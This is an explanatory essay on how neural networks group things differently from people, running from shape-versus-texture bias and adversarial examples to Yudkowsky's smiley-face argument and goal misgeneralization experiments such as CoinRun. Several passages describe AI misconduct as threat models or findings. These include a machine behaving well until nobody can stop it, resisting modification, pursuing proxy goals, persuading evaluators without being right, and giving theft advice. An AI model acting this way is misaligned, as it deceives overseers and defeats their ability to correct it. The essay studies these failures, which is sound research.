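Small differences between models in such a table may mean little. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated error bars for earlier results of this kind and found that the error bars of different models overlap. The gap between models and people remained after accounting for this uncertainty.

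Blurring puts OpenCLIP's score halfway between Imagen's and the human score. Wolff and colleagues suggest that this is because the eye's optics and early visual processing also filter out fine detail, especially when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. The network had been receiving information that the people did not get. More generally, researchers can mistake a difference in performance for a difference in ability. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) responds to the psychologist Chaz Firestone's call for a "species-fair comparison" by measuring networks with a procedure closer to the one psychologists use with children.

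The objection explains only part of the gap, because people still agree with one another more than the blurred network agrees with them. Dreyfus might also have welcomed this explanation. If people make similar mistakes partly because they have similar eyes, then the body helps determine which things look alike to us, although here a simple filter was enough to imitate its effect.

### Was it texture at all?

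Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the cue-conflict test was unfair to both networks and people. The textures contained colour and pieces of outline, and they filled the background as well as the object, so the images gave networks more information about texture than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

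Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling the squares. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up an object's overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered pictures, and this time people chose from a list of names. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that some of them kept.

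| Observer | Outline broken up | Parts broken up | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 did well when the texture was weak and badly when shuffling broke up the parts but left the texture intact. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied on local shape, meaning the shapes of small parts, rather than mainly on texture. Better training greatly reduced this reliance without a change of architecture, and CLIP came very close to the human figures. The cue also varied with the task, as the same architecture relied more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images.

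Their method has weaknesses too. As they acknowledge, the filter leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds artificial edges that might cause errors unrelated to shape. They also chose most of the pictures from those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. The 2018 experiment counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, so a network that answered "bottle" may have recognized the shapes of small bottles. Either way, older networks depended much more than people on small-scale detail.

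The newest measurements support a more moderate version of the original claim. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which textures the old test showed. They also note that the percentage of shape choices doesn't show how well a network recognizes either cue, since a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right. Their replacement test uses 6,000 pictures, each showing only a shape or only a texture, and scores how high a network ranks the right label among all the labels it could give. By this measure, ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49, or almost exactly even, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures. Larger models, including OpenCLIP, prefer shape.

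But showing each cue by itself tests which cues a network can use, not which one it follows when they disagree. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used a cue-conflict test and still found that standard networks mostly followed texture on small images, while training with language guidance moved them towards shape. So by 2026, it was no longer accurate to say that networks in general recognize objects by texture, because the preference for texture depends on the training, the model and the test, and is weaker or reversed in many large models. The evidence that people and networks fail on different pictures has held up better.

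### Changes too small to see

A network that classifies ordinary pictures as people do can classify slightly altered ones very differently. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually by very little, to make a network give a wrong answer. For instance, an altered photograph of an apple can still look like an apple to us while the network classifies it, with high confidence, as a toaster.

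Attackers can find such a change with back-propagation. They keep the connection strengths fixed and calculate how to change each pixel to raise the score for "toaster".

Tiny changes can have a large effect because a picture has so many pixels. Suppose the score is a simple weighted sum,

score = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a brightness value between 0 and 1. An attacker who moves every value by 0.01 in whichever direction helps raises the score by 0.01 times the total size of the weights. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.01, the score rises by about 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.04. Real networks are not simple sums, but for small enough changes they behave much like one.

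This explains how small changes can add up, but not why a network should give weight to patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these patterns predict the label. They call the patterns non-robust features because a small change to the picture can alter them.

Their main experiment built a training set whose labels would look wrong to a person. They changed ordinary pictures slightly so that a trained network gave each one a different label, then stored it under that label. For example, a picture of a dog might become an adversarial example for "cat" and be labeled a cat, although it still looked like a dog. A new network trained only on these pictures did well on new, unaltered photographs with their correct labels. It could only have learned what cats look like from the small changes, so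 those changes must have contained something that real photographs of cats also contain.

In one version, the visible content consistently matched the wrong label. For example, every picture of a dog was labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible dogs would have called real dogs cats, but the new network still learned from the invisible features. In the reverse experiment, the researchers removed non-robust features from the training pictures. Networks trained on the result were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. The account also explains why a change designed to fool one network often fools others, since they learn the same features from similar data.

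This account does not cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes others as "adversarial bugs", which exploit weaknesses in a particular network's connection strengths rather than any pattern in the data.

If networks rely on fine patterns that people don't perceive, one remedy is to train them on pictures at several levels of detail. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, trained classifiers on stacks of copies of the same picture at different resolutions. According to the essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, people can understand the changes that still fooled these networks. The attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and making the white of the cloud into snow, and it turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. To people, these changes also make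 the pictures look more like a mountain or a dinosaur, so on these examples the network's measure of similarity was much closer to ours.

Researchers dispute how far this goes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reported that attacks designed for the method could still defeat it, and Fort replied in 2025 that the attacks contained implementation errors. If small, unrecognizable changes can still fool these networks, then the cloud and the elephant make their concepts look more human than they are.

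### When the cue is a real regularity

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) draws on work by Ilyas and colleagues to argue that features people can't make sense of may carry useful information about the world, so relying on them is not necessarily a mistake. The title refers to Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a predicate that nobody expects to hold for new emeralds. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues studied, by contrast, did predict the labels of new pictures.

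Hubert Dreyfus rejected the hope that networks unlike our brains might make generalizations worth learning from, and these results count against him. Designers also do not always want a network to use human cues. A medical diagnosis system may be useful precisely because it detects something doctors miss. Wolff and colleagues think that a machine more accurate than people must use some features people do not, in which case its errors should also differ from ours.

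People may also be able to pick up some of the cues that networks respond to, even if they would not use those cues to name an object themselves. Buckner describes experiments in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give each one. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at rates well above chance.

Correct predictions on new pictures are limited evidence that a feature belongs to the things pictured. The hospital token also predicted pneumonia on new scans, as long as they came from the same hospitals. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on new photographs from the same kind of collection, so their results can't show whether a feature belongs to cats or to the way the collection's photographs of cats came about. Buckner proposes a theory of artifacts, the patterns that come from the process of recording or analysing data, which would help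 researchers tell when these patterns are misleading and when they are useful.

Whether a cue is suitable also depends on what the network is for. The token predicts very well which scans in an archive are labeled "pneumonia", but it is a very poor basis for deciding whom to treat. The non-robust features of a cat are useful for sorting unaltered photographs, but anyone who can change the pixels can add those features to a picture of a dog.

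## How does an objection about intelligence become a worry about safety?

The Dreyfuses expected a network with a different sense of similarity from ours to be incompetent. Writers on alignment start from the same difference, but they think such a network might be very capable. The difference would then appear in the goals it pursued.

The objection about intelligence becomes a worry about safety only if a machine can be capable without sharing our goals. In 1988, Dreyfus and Dreyfus held that a network learning from its own experience would make humanlike associations only if it shared our needs, desires and emotions and had a humanlike body that could be injured. Taken strictly, this means a machine can't become intelligent in our world without first wanting roughly what we want. That would be reassuring, because a highly capable machine with alien goals could hardly exist. The safety worry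 is that a system may competently pursue a goal or value extended along a dimension its makers did not intend.

### A galaxy of tiny smiles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, took this step in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He was criticizing a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted intelligent machines to love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what they had learned into more intelligent machines as basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever those machines had just done.

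Yudkowsky retold the tank story and then asked whether a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley-face as a smile. If so, a superintelligent machine that took its goal from that network might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley-faces. He called this a technical failure, in which a program runs exactly as written but does not do what its programmer thinks it does.

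The machine would appear to work at first, because while it is weak it can get smiles only by doing things that please people. Yudkowsky assumed that nobody could modify a superhuman machine without its consent, so once the machine is powerful enough to manufacture smiles, it may be too late to correct it. The tank network, by contrast, failed on the army's next batch of photographs, when its mistake had done little harm.

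### Did the argument come from the Dreyfuses?

No source shows that Dreyfus's objection became a worry about safety. In a footnote to the tank story, Yudkowsky warns that the story may be apocryphal and points to two retellings, a neural-network tutorial by Crochat and Franklin from 2000 and a web page by Neil Fraser. A Korean translation of the draft, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, reproduces the reference list in English, which includes the tutorial but nothing by either Dreyfus.

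The details also suggest that Yudkowsky took the story from another source. In the Dreyfuses' version, the tanks stood in sunshine, and the researchers themselves took the extra photographs. Yudkowsky's version has 200 photographs, half of them held back, with the tanks under cloud and a suspicious Pentagon running its own tests. His details all appear in Fraser's page from 1998, as quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. That history credits Hubert Dreyfus with establishing the story in print and spreading it, so Yudkowsky may have got the anecdote from him indirectly, through several retellings. But two people could easily have thought of the argument about what counts as the same type separately, and without better evidence, the similarity does not show that Yudkowsky got it from Dreyfus.

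Yudkowsky used the story again in a blog post and in a later book chapter. In 2017, two programmers quoted his version to explain why they built a tool that shows which parts of a picture a network relies on. When they tried it on a picture of a tank, covering the treads affected the network, but covering the sky had little effect.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* began as an attempt to find Yudkowsky a proper source for the tank story and ended by advising people to stop telling it, because it makes networks sound like toys that fail in obvious and amusing ways. The essay treats a system that competently pursues the wrong goal as a greater concern than one that pursues the right goal badly because someone collected its data carelessly. Bad data tends to cause visible errors, which can then become new training examples, but if the goal itself is wrong, a better learning algorithm makes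 the system more dangerous.

### Could anything so clever be so stupid?

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that Yudkowsky's smiley-face example contradicted itself, because the machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley-face from a human face. He added that even simple networks could learn that distinction. Hibbard was much more hopeful about machines than the Dreyfuses, but he made the same inference, that a machine that groups things oddly is stupid.

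Yudkowsky offered an answer in his email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006). He wrote that AI researchers tend to measure stupidity by distance from their own goals, because all their intelligence goes into finding things that fit those goals. An army could have used a network the size of a galaxy to find tanks and got the same result. The result looks foolish only when compared with the programmers' idea of what they wanted, which the network never had access to. Dreyfus also limited his claim to human judgment, writing that disembodied creatures would look stupid "to us".

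The 2008 blog post *Magical Categories* separates two abilities that Hibbard treated as one. Telling two pictures apart is trivial, since a computer only has to check whether all their pixels match. Deciding whether both are examples of a smile is a different problem. People can easily tell a painting from a person, yet they still say that the Mona Lisa is smiling. In the same way, a machine could know every difference between a smiling face and a molecular smiley-face and still have a goal that counts both as smiles.

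Hibbard has a point about this example, since a machine trained on enough faces, drawings and sculptures might well exclude tiny smileys. *Magical Categories* allows for this and supposes that the machine's concept of a smile matches Hibbard's in every case. It argues that such a machine would still behave well while it was weak and would later wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The machine would be right about what counts as a smile, but smiles were a proxy for happiness, which means they went along with the intended goal in training but may not elsewhere.

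By 2004 Hibbard had revised his proposal so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is, with people's agreement as reinforcement. Yudkowsky replied that this moves the problem to the concept of agreement, because the machine could mass-produce anything it put in the same class as a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

A later essay by Richard Loosemore, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, renews Hibbard's complaint. If a person proposed to make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains so that they enjoyed sitting in bottles of dopamine, most people would take it as a sign of insanity. Loosemore asks what strange definition of intelligence would count a machine that proposed this as superintelligent. But refusing to call the machine intelligent does not make it any worse at planning, and the worry depends on its ability to plan. To remove the worry,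 the complaint would have to show that nothing can plan well unless it also judges its goals as a sane person would.

### The safety version in four premises

The worry rests on four claims:

1. Training leaves open how a goal extends to new cases.
2. The learner fills the gap by its own similarity metric.
3. For some things people value, that metric differs from ours.
4. A capable system acts on the difference, with serious results.

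*Magical Categories* counts possible concepts to support the claim that training leaves the goal open. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures. A concept can include or exclude each of them, which gives 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible concepts. The calculation is easier to follow for pictures two pixels wide and two high. There are 16 such pictures and 65,536 ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. After a teacher has labelled ten pictures, 64 of those ways still fit the labels. Any unlabelled picture is a smile in 32 of them and not in the other 32.

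Adding more examples of the same kind would not close every gap. The post mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody labelling those pictures would have had to think about life support.

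This premise would gain support if systems with equally good training records went on to pursue different goals. It would lose support if training could be varied enough to distinguish between all the candidate goals that matter, or if people could keep correcting a system for as long as it was in use. Yudkowsky's example assumes that such correction is impossible.

It is almost true by definition that the learner fills the gap by its own similarity metric, since the metric is whatever determines how a learner extends its training. The substantive claim is that the metric comes from the learner rather than from the data or the world. Researchers can test this by training learners of different designs, or with different random starts, on the same examples. If the learners then extend the goal differently, something about the learner determines how it extends. If they all extend it alike, the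 cause is probably the data or the world. A system that asked people about every doubtful case would rely on their metric more than its own, although it would still need some way to recognize doubtful cases.

Neither claim implies that anything will go wrong, since a learner could fill every gap by its own metric and still agree with us each time. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether the metric differs from ours for things people value. *Magical Categories* argues that it will, because the boundaries of concepts for such things depend on many other values at once. Someone who rejects a molecular smiley-face looks at its shape, but also knows that they don't want a galaxy full of them. The post calls this kind of concept an "unnatural category" and warns that people underestimate how complicated their concepts are because they apply them unconsciously.

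Yudkowsky (2006) gives a more general reason in the chapter's draft. Human minds occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds, and two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. This is weak support, because the variety of possible designs is little evidence about the ones people build, which mostly learn from things people have written, photographed and labelled.

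Better evidence would come from asking systems about new cases of honesty or harm on which people agree. The premise would gain support if systems that did well in training often gave different answers from people. It would lose support if their answers matched, especially on cases researchers had chosen because the possible cues would lead to different answers. Cases that divide people show little either way, because there is no single human answer to compare with the system's.

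Under the last premise, a difference in how things are classified can change what happens in the world. A classifier only labels the inputs it is given, and molecular smiley-faces don't occur in nature. But an agent can make them, and its search for whatever scores highest can lead it to cases its makers never thought of.

Suppose one in 10,000 ways of producing a "smile" yields a counterfeit, and a machine's classifier scores every counterfeit above every real smile. A machine that compares ten ways at random and picks the highest-scoring one will choose a counterfeit about once in 1,000 attempts. A machine that compares 100,000 ways will choose a counterfeit almost every time. Both machines use the same classifier, so a safe record with the weaker machine would be poor evidence that the stronger one is safe.

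Experiments in which trained agents keep their abilities in a new situation but pursue an unintended goal would support this premise. Systems that become cautious when a case is unlike their training would count against it, as would makers who reliably notice the difference in time. Noticing may be harder if, as a reader argued in a comment under *Magical Categories*, a machine that understood its position would gain far more from smiles it could manufacture later than from pleasing its programmers now. It would then have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it.

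### Success at ordinary tasks

Networks without bodies, needs or feelings now hold conversations, write working programs and label photographs very accurately. If sharing our sense of similarity requires a human form of life, they should not be able to do this. Either these networks have picked up enough of that sense in another way, or the tasks need less of it than the Dreyfuses thought. Both possibilities count against the prediction that such systems would be incompetent.

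The four premises still stand because none of them implies that prediction. Ordinary tasks reveal a difference in goals only when the goals lead to different actions. A system that wants people to be happy and one that wants them to smile may do the same things all day in an office or a hospital, and both will be rated well.

If a system uses "honest" or "cruel" as people do across thousands of unfamiliar conversations, that is still some evidence against the premise that its metric differs from ours, because it could have failed to do so. Each such success rules out more of the ways the two metrics could differ. But the system may know how people use a word without that knowledge directing what it does, as with Yudkowsky's machine, which could recognize a human face perfectly well.

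### How large would the difference be?

The premises imply only that a network's concepts differ from ours. We can't infer the size of that difference from the huge number of concepts that fit the training examples, because no learner picks among them at random. A learner that did would do no better than chance on new pictures. Real networks do far better, so their similarity metrics already exclude nearly all the concepts that fit. Researchers have to measure how much the remaining ones differ from ours, including by comparing networks with one another and with people.

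The harm also doesn't depend simply on how many cases the two metrics disagree about. A system could disagree with us about millions of cases that never arise without causing harm. In the calculation above, one way in 10,000 was enough for disaster, but only because the counterfeits scored higher than real smiles and the machine could reach them. Yudkowsky's example also assumes a machine with a single fixed goal, no limit on how far it pursues that goal, and the power to prevent anyone from changing it. None of these conditions follows from the first three premises, so anyone who predicts serious results has to argue for them separately.

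## Do trained agents pursue the wrong goal in new situations?

For a long time, the fourth premise, that a capable system will act on a difference between its concepts and ours, rested on imagined examples, such as the machine that makes smiley-faces. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reported the first experiments in which trained agents kept their abilities in a new situation but used them for something their makers did not intend. They called this goal misgeneralization. The agents were small networks trained by reinforcement learning to play simple video games.

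### A coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the enemies and jumped over the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

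The agent was rewarded for the right thing, but in every training level going right earned exactly as much as going to the coin, so the points did not reinforce one more than the other. The network that learned to tell stars from moons had also relied on position, but it could only guess once the shapes moved, whereas the CoinRun agent still played well when the coin was moved.

Agents went for the coin far more often when it was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, and moving it in more levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere when the training coins were spread over the last fifth of each level. Such small changes to training are not always enough. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a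 region around the top right corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until they had made that region quite large.

### Keys, partners and needless questions

A proxy can mislead an agent even if it never matched the intended goal perfectly. In another of the 2022 games, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses each key to open one chest. Only opening chests earns points. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the corner of the screen, where the keys it already had were displayed.

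Shah and colleagues found an example that nobody had designed to go wrong. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, gaining points for a correct choice and losing them for a wrong one. During training, it was often accompanied by a partner that knew the order, so following the partner was a good strategy. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent still followed and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the points it was losing. When they instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck and lost few points. It lost many more with the bad partner because it was still good at following.

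Language models can make a similar mistake without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion connection strengths, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the unknown values in an expression such as x + y − 3 and then works it out. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher then asked the right questions about expressions with one or three unknowns, but when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The examples fitted both the rule of asking about whatever is unknown and the rule of always asking at least one question.

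Letting an agent keep learning does not always prevent the problem. In another experiment, an agent earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more points. Once it was skilled, it usually destroyed the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees. In a version where an empty forest never grew back, the agent cut down every tree, and further learning could not correct the mistake.

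### Wrong reward, lost ability or wrong goal?

Goal misgeneralization is different from a badly specified reward, which reinforces behaviour its designers do not want. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. To tell the two apart, we need to know how the training reward would have scored the bad behaviour. In CoinRun, running past the coin would have earned nothing, so the reward was not badly specified.

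The distinction is harder to apply when people provide the scores. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues argue that the model had generalized wrongly if the raters would have preferred a refusal. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have approved of such answers, in which case the ratings were at fault. Shah and colleagues don't decide between these explanations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can also occur in one system.

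An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has lost its ability, and that is a different failure. Langosco and colleagues separate it from goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that something pursuing a goal produced the path, and the other is that a device following a fixed rule did. Each explanation covers many possible goals R or devices d, so they add up how probable the path would be under each one, weighted by how plausible that goal or device was beforehand:

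p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × weight of R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × weight of d

An agent's goal has misgeneralized if its reward in the new situation is low and p_agent is on average greater than p_device. When this test was applied in a small grid world, the probability that a path came from an agent was above 99.9% for a path to the goal's old location and about 7% for a path that became aimless when the starting point moved. The sums become intractable in larger worlds, so the researchers inferred the goal in the video games by watching the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this definition of misgeneralization doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

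Shah and colleagues have a looser definition that covers any learning system. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further training or a better prompt would get it to perform the task well. Its behaviour there must instead fit a different task, which its behaviour in training also fitted.

### Red crosses and blue diamonds

None of these definitions predicts which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Choosing the gem was a mistake only if the researchers wanted the agent to find lines, and nothing in the training showed whether they did.

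Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents saw small mazes as pictures and earned a reward for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a second goal, a different one of the eight red or black objects. This added 96 agents, for a total of 108.

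Brown and Young then tested each agent on pairs of objects. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. They ran every agent in 100 mazes for each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any. Training had not rewarded choosing either object in a pair over the other, so the agents might have chosen erratically.

Their choices turned out to be fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose A over B with probability

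1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

This uses only 24 scores to account for all 276 pairs, so it can't fit an agent that tends to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Because the predictions were based on the agent's other choices, they show that its preferences were consistent but don't explain where those preferences came from.

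Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on which shape the agent was trained on. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, mattered least of the colours.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage had never rewarded either. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and partly blocked the agent from learning to value the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses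 did.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates the training using ten numbers in place of the agent's 4.8 million connection strengths.

First, the method describes each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1 and the rest are 0. The value of the object to the agent is

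v = φ · Sw

where S is a table of numbers that is the same for all agents. If objects a and b are both in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching a first is

e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1)

where the 1 stands for running out of time without reaching either.

Next, the method simulates training on a goal by changing w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the probability of reaching that goal. It adds a bonus for leaving the outcome uncertain, and a number τ sets its size. The bonus stops the goal's value from growing past 1/τ. If there is a second training stage, it starts from the first stage's final w.

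Finally, the method compares its predictions with what the real agents did and adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error. These amount to 57 adjustable numbers for 298 agents, including 190 that Brown and Young trained later in mazes that also contained an object with no reward.

The fitted method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs that were not near-ties, or 79.0% when Brown and Young left out outcomes where the agent reached neither object. These figures come from the agents used for fitting, but the method's error was barely higher for other agents. A version that used only the last training stage got 77.3%, so the earlier stages mattered too. Ignoring the order of the stages reduced accuracy only to 87.1%, even though Brown and Young found clear effects of order among agents whose two goals shared a feature.

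The table S also shows which objects are alike for these agents. Each step of simulated training on a goal g changes the value of another object h in proportion to φ_h · SSᵀφ_g, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. If w starts at zero and training continues until the goal's value reaches 1/τ, the value of h becomes

(1/τ) × (φ_h · SSᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g)

The fraction is the share of the goal's value that passes to h. SSᵀ therefore acts as a similarity metric, and it is the tangent kernel of the ten-number model. Brown and Young's fitted numbers imply the following shares:

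| Trained on | Other object | Share of the goal's value |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross | 63% |
| Red cross | Red ring | 25% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond | 42% |
| Red diamond | Red ring | 47% |

By this measure, a red cross is much more like a blue cross than a red ring, but a red diamond is slightly more like a red ring than a blue diamond.

The same numbers help explain the effects of earlier training. A red cross has little in common with a blue diamond, so in the model, training on the cross leaves the diamond with about 91% of its earlier value. But training on a red diamond first gives a red cross 42% of the value it needs. Later training on the red cross has to add only the other 58%, and some of that goes to red rather than to the cross shape.

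This comes close to measuring the similarity metric that Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought a network would have. It does not show how much of the metric comes from the network itself, because all the agents had the same design and were placed in the same kind of maze. The low value of black may well come from the maze walls. Shape is also not the stronger cue for all maze agents, since Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the yellow gem over the line. Brown and Young list as further limits that they trained each agent from only one random start and assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape.

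### Training on the levels where an agent does worst

If designers know which cues go together in training, they can add levels that separate them, as with the moved coins. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to find such levels without knowing the proxy in advance.

Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns at least 0.99 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can count as good enough if the share of levels where the proxy and the true goal differ is no larger than the shortfall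 that training tolerates.

Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets on a level and the most that any agent could get there. A second program, the adversary, picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to minimize this worst-case regret. For the mouse that always goes to the corner, the adversary would pick levels with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within a small amount ε of the minimum earns a reward within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

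The experiments used three grid worlds. The cheese was usually in the corner in one and on a dish in another, and the third was a version of keys and chests. With ordinary training, the agents pursued the proxy goal unless about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal, or about 1% in the dish world. Methods that chose levels by regret worked with smaller shares of these levels. In the corner world, all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels placed it elsewhere.

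The guarantee assumes a perfect adversary, and the real ones fell short. When levels that expose the wrong goal were too rare, some adversaries never found enough of them. Regret is also hard to estimate, because the best possible score for a level is usually unknown. In the keys and chests task, training with the more flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training when the adversary had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts, but did very well when the researchers calculated it.

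A more basic limit is that the method needs a correct reward on the unusual levels. A program can easily check whether a mouse reached the cheese, but the method wouldn't help an agent learn whether to switch off someone's life support if nobody had decided the right answer. The method also can't protect an agent in situations its designers can't produce before deploying it.

### Is "goal" the right word?

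Shah and colleagues' definition does not require a network to contain anything like a desire, or even a representation of its goal. They apply "goal misgeneralization" to image classifiers too, so by their definition the network that recognized hospitals instead of pneumonia has the misgeneralized goal of detecting the hospital. When "goal" is used this broadly, it means little more than "shortcut". The safety worry applies only to a system that finds new ways to reach the same end when circumstances change.

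The CoinRun agent does some of this, since it gets to the end of levels it has never seen. But it is harder to say what its goal is after looking at its two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimate guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that this estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level, and that the presence of a coin made no significant difference to it. They then let the agent pass through the wall. If the actor were pursuing the highest estimate, the agent should have stayed near the wall. In all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

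This behaviour fits a goal of moving right, but it also fits a habit of moving right and avoiding obstacles. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not show that a network represents an objective and searches for ways to reach it. Brown and Young have better evidence for something like a goal, because their agents chose consistently over hundreds of pairs. Even there, "preference" is a safer word than "goal", since a simple attraction to certain colours and shapes could produce the same choices.

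*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world works and a learned model of what is rewarding. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. This prediction applies to agents that plan this way, and nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent does.

### From mazes to large models

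The CoinRun, keys and chests, and Gopher experiments show that an agent can be good at its task and still pursue something else, which the Dreyfuses and Hibbard did not expect. They don't show how often this happens, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites all three experiments and calls studies of goal misgeneralization the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence", which is too strong.

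They suggest measuring this by changing features that never vary in training, one at a time, and counting how many changes cause the failure. Their hypothetical example is an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange its user's meetings in restaurants. During the pandemic, it might keep booking tables and even talk the user out of a video call. A large model's training leaves many features fixed, but it also contains far more variety than a maze, and in CoinRun a little variety was enough.

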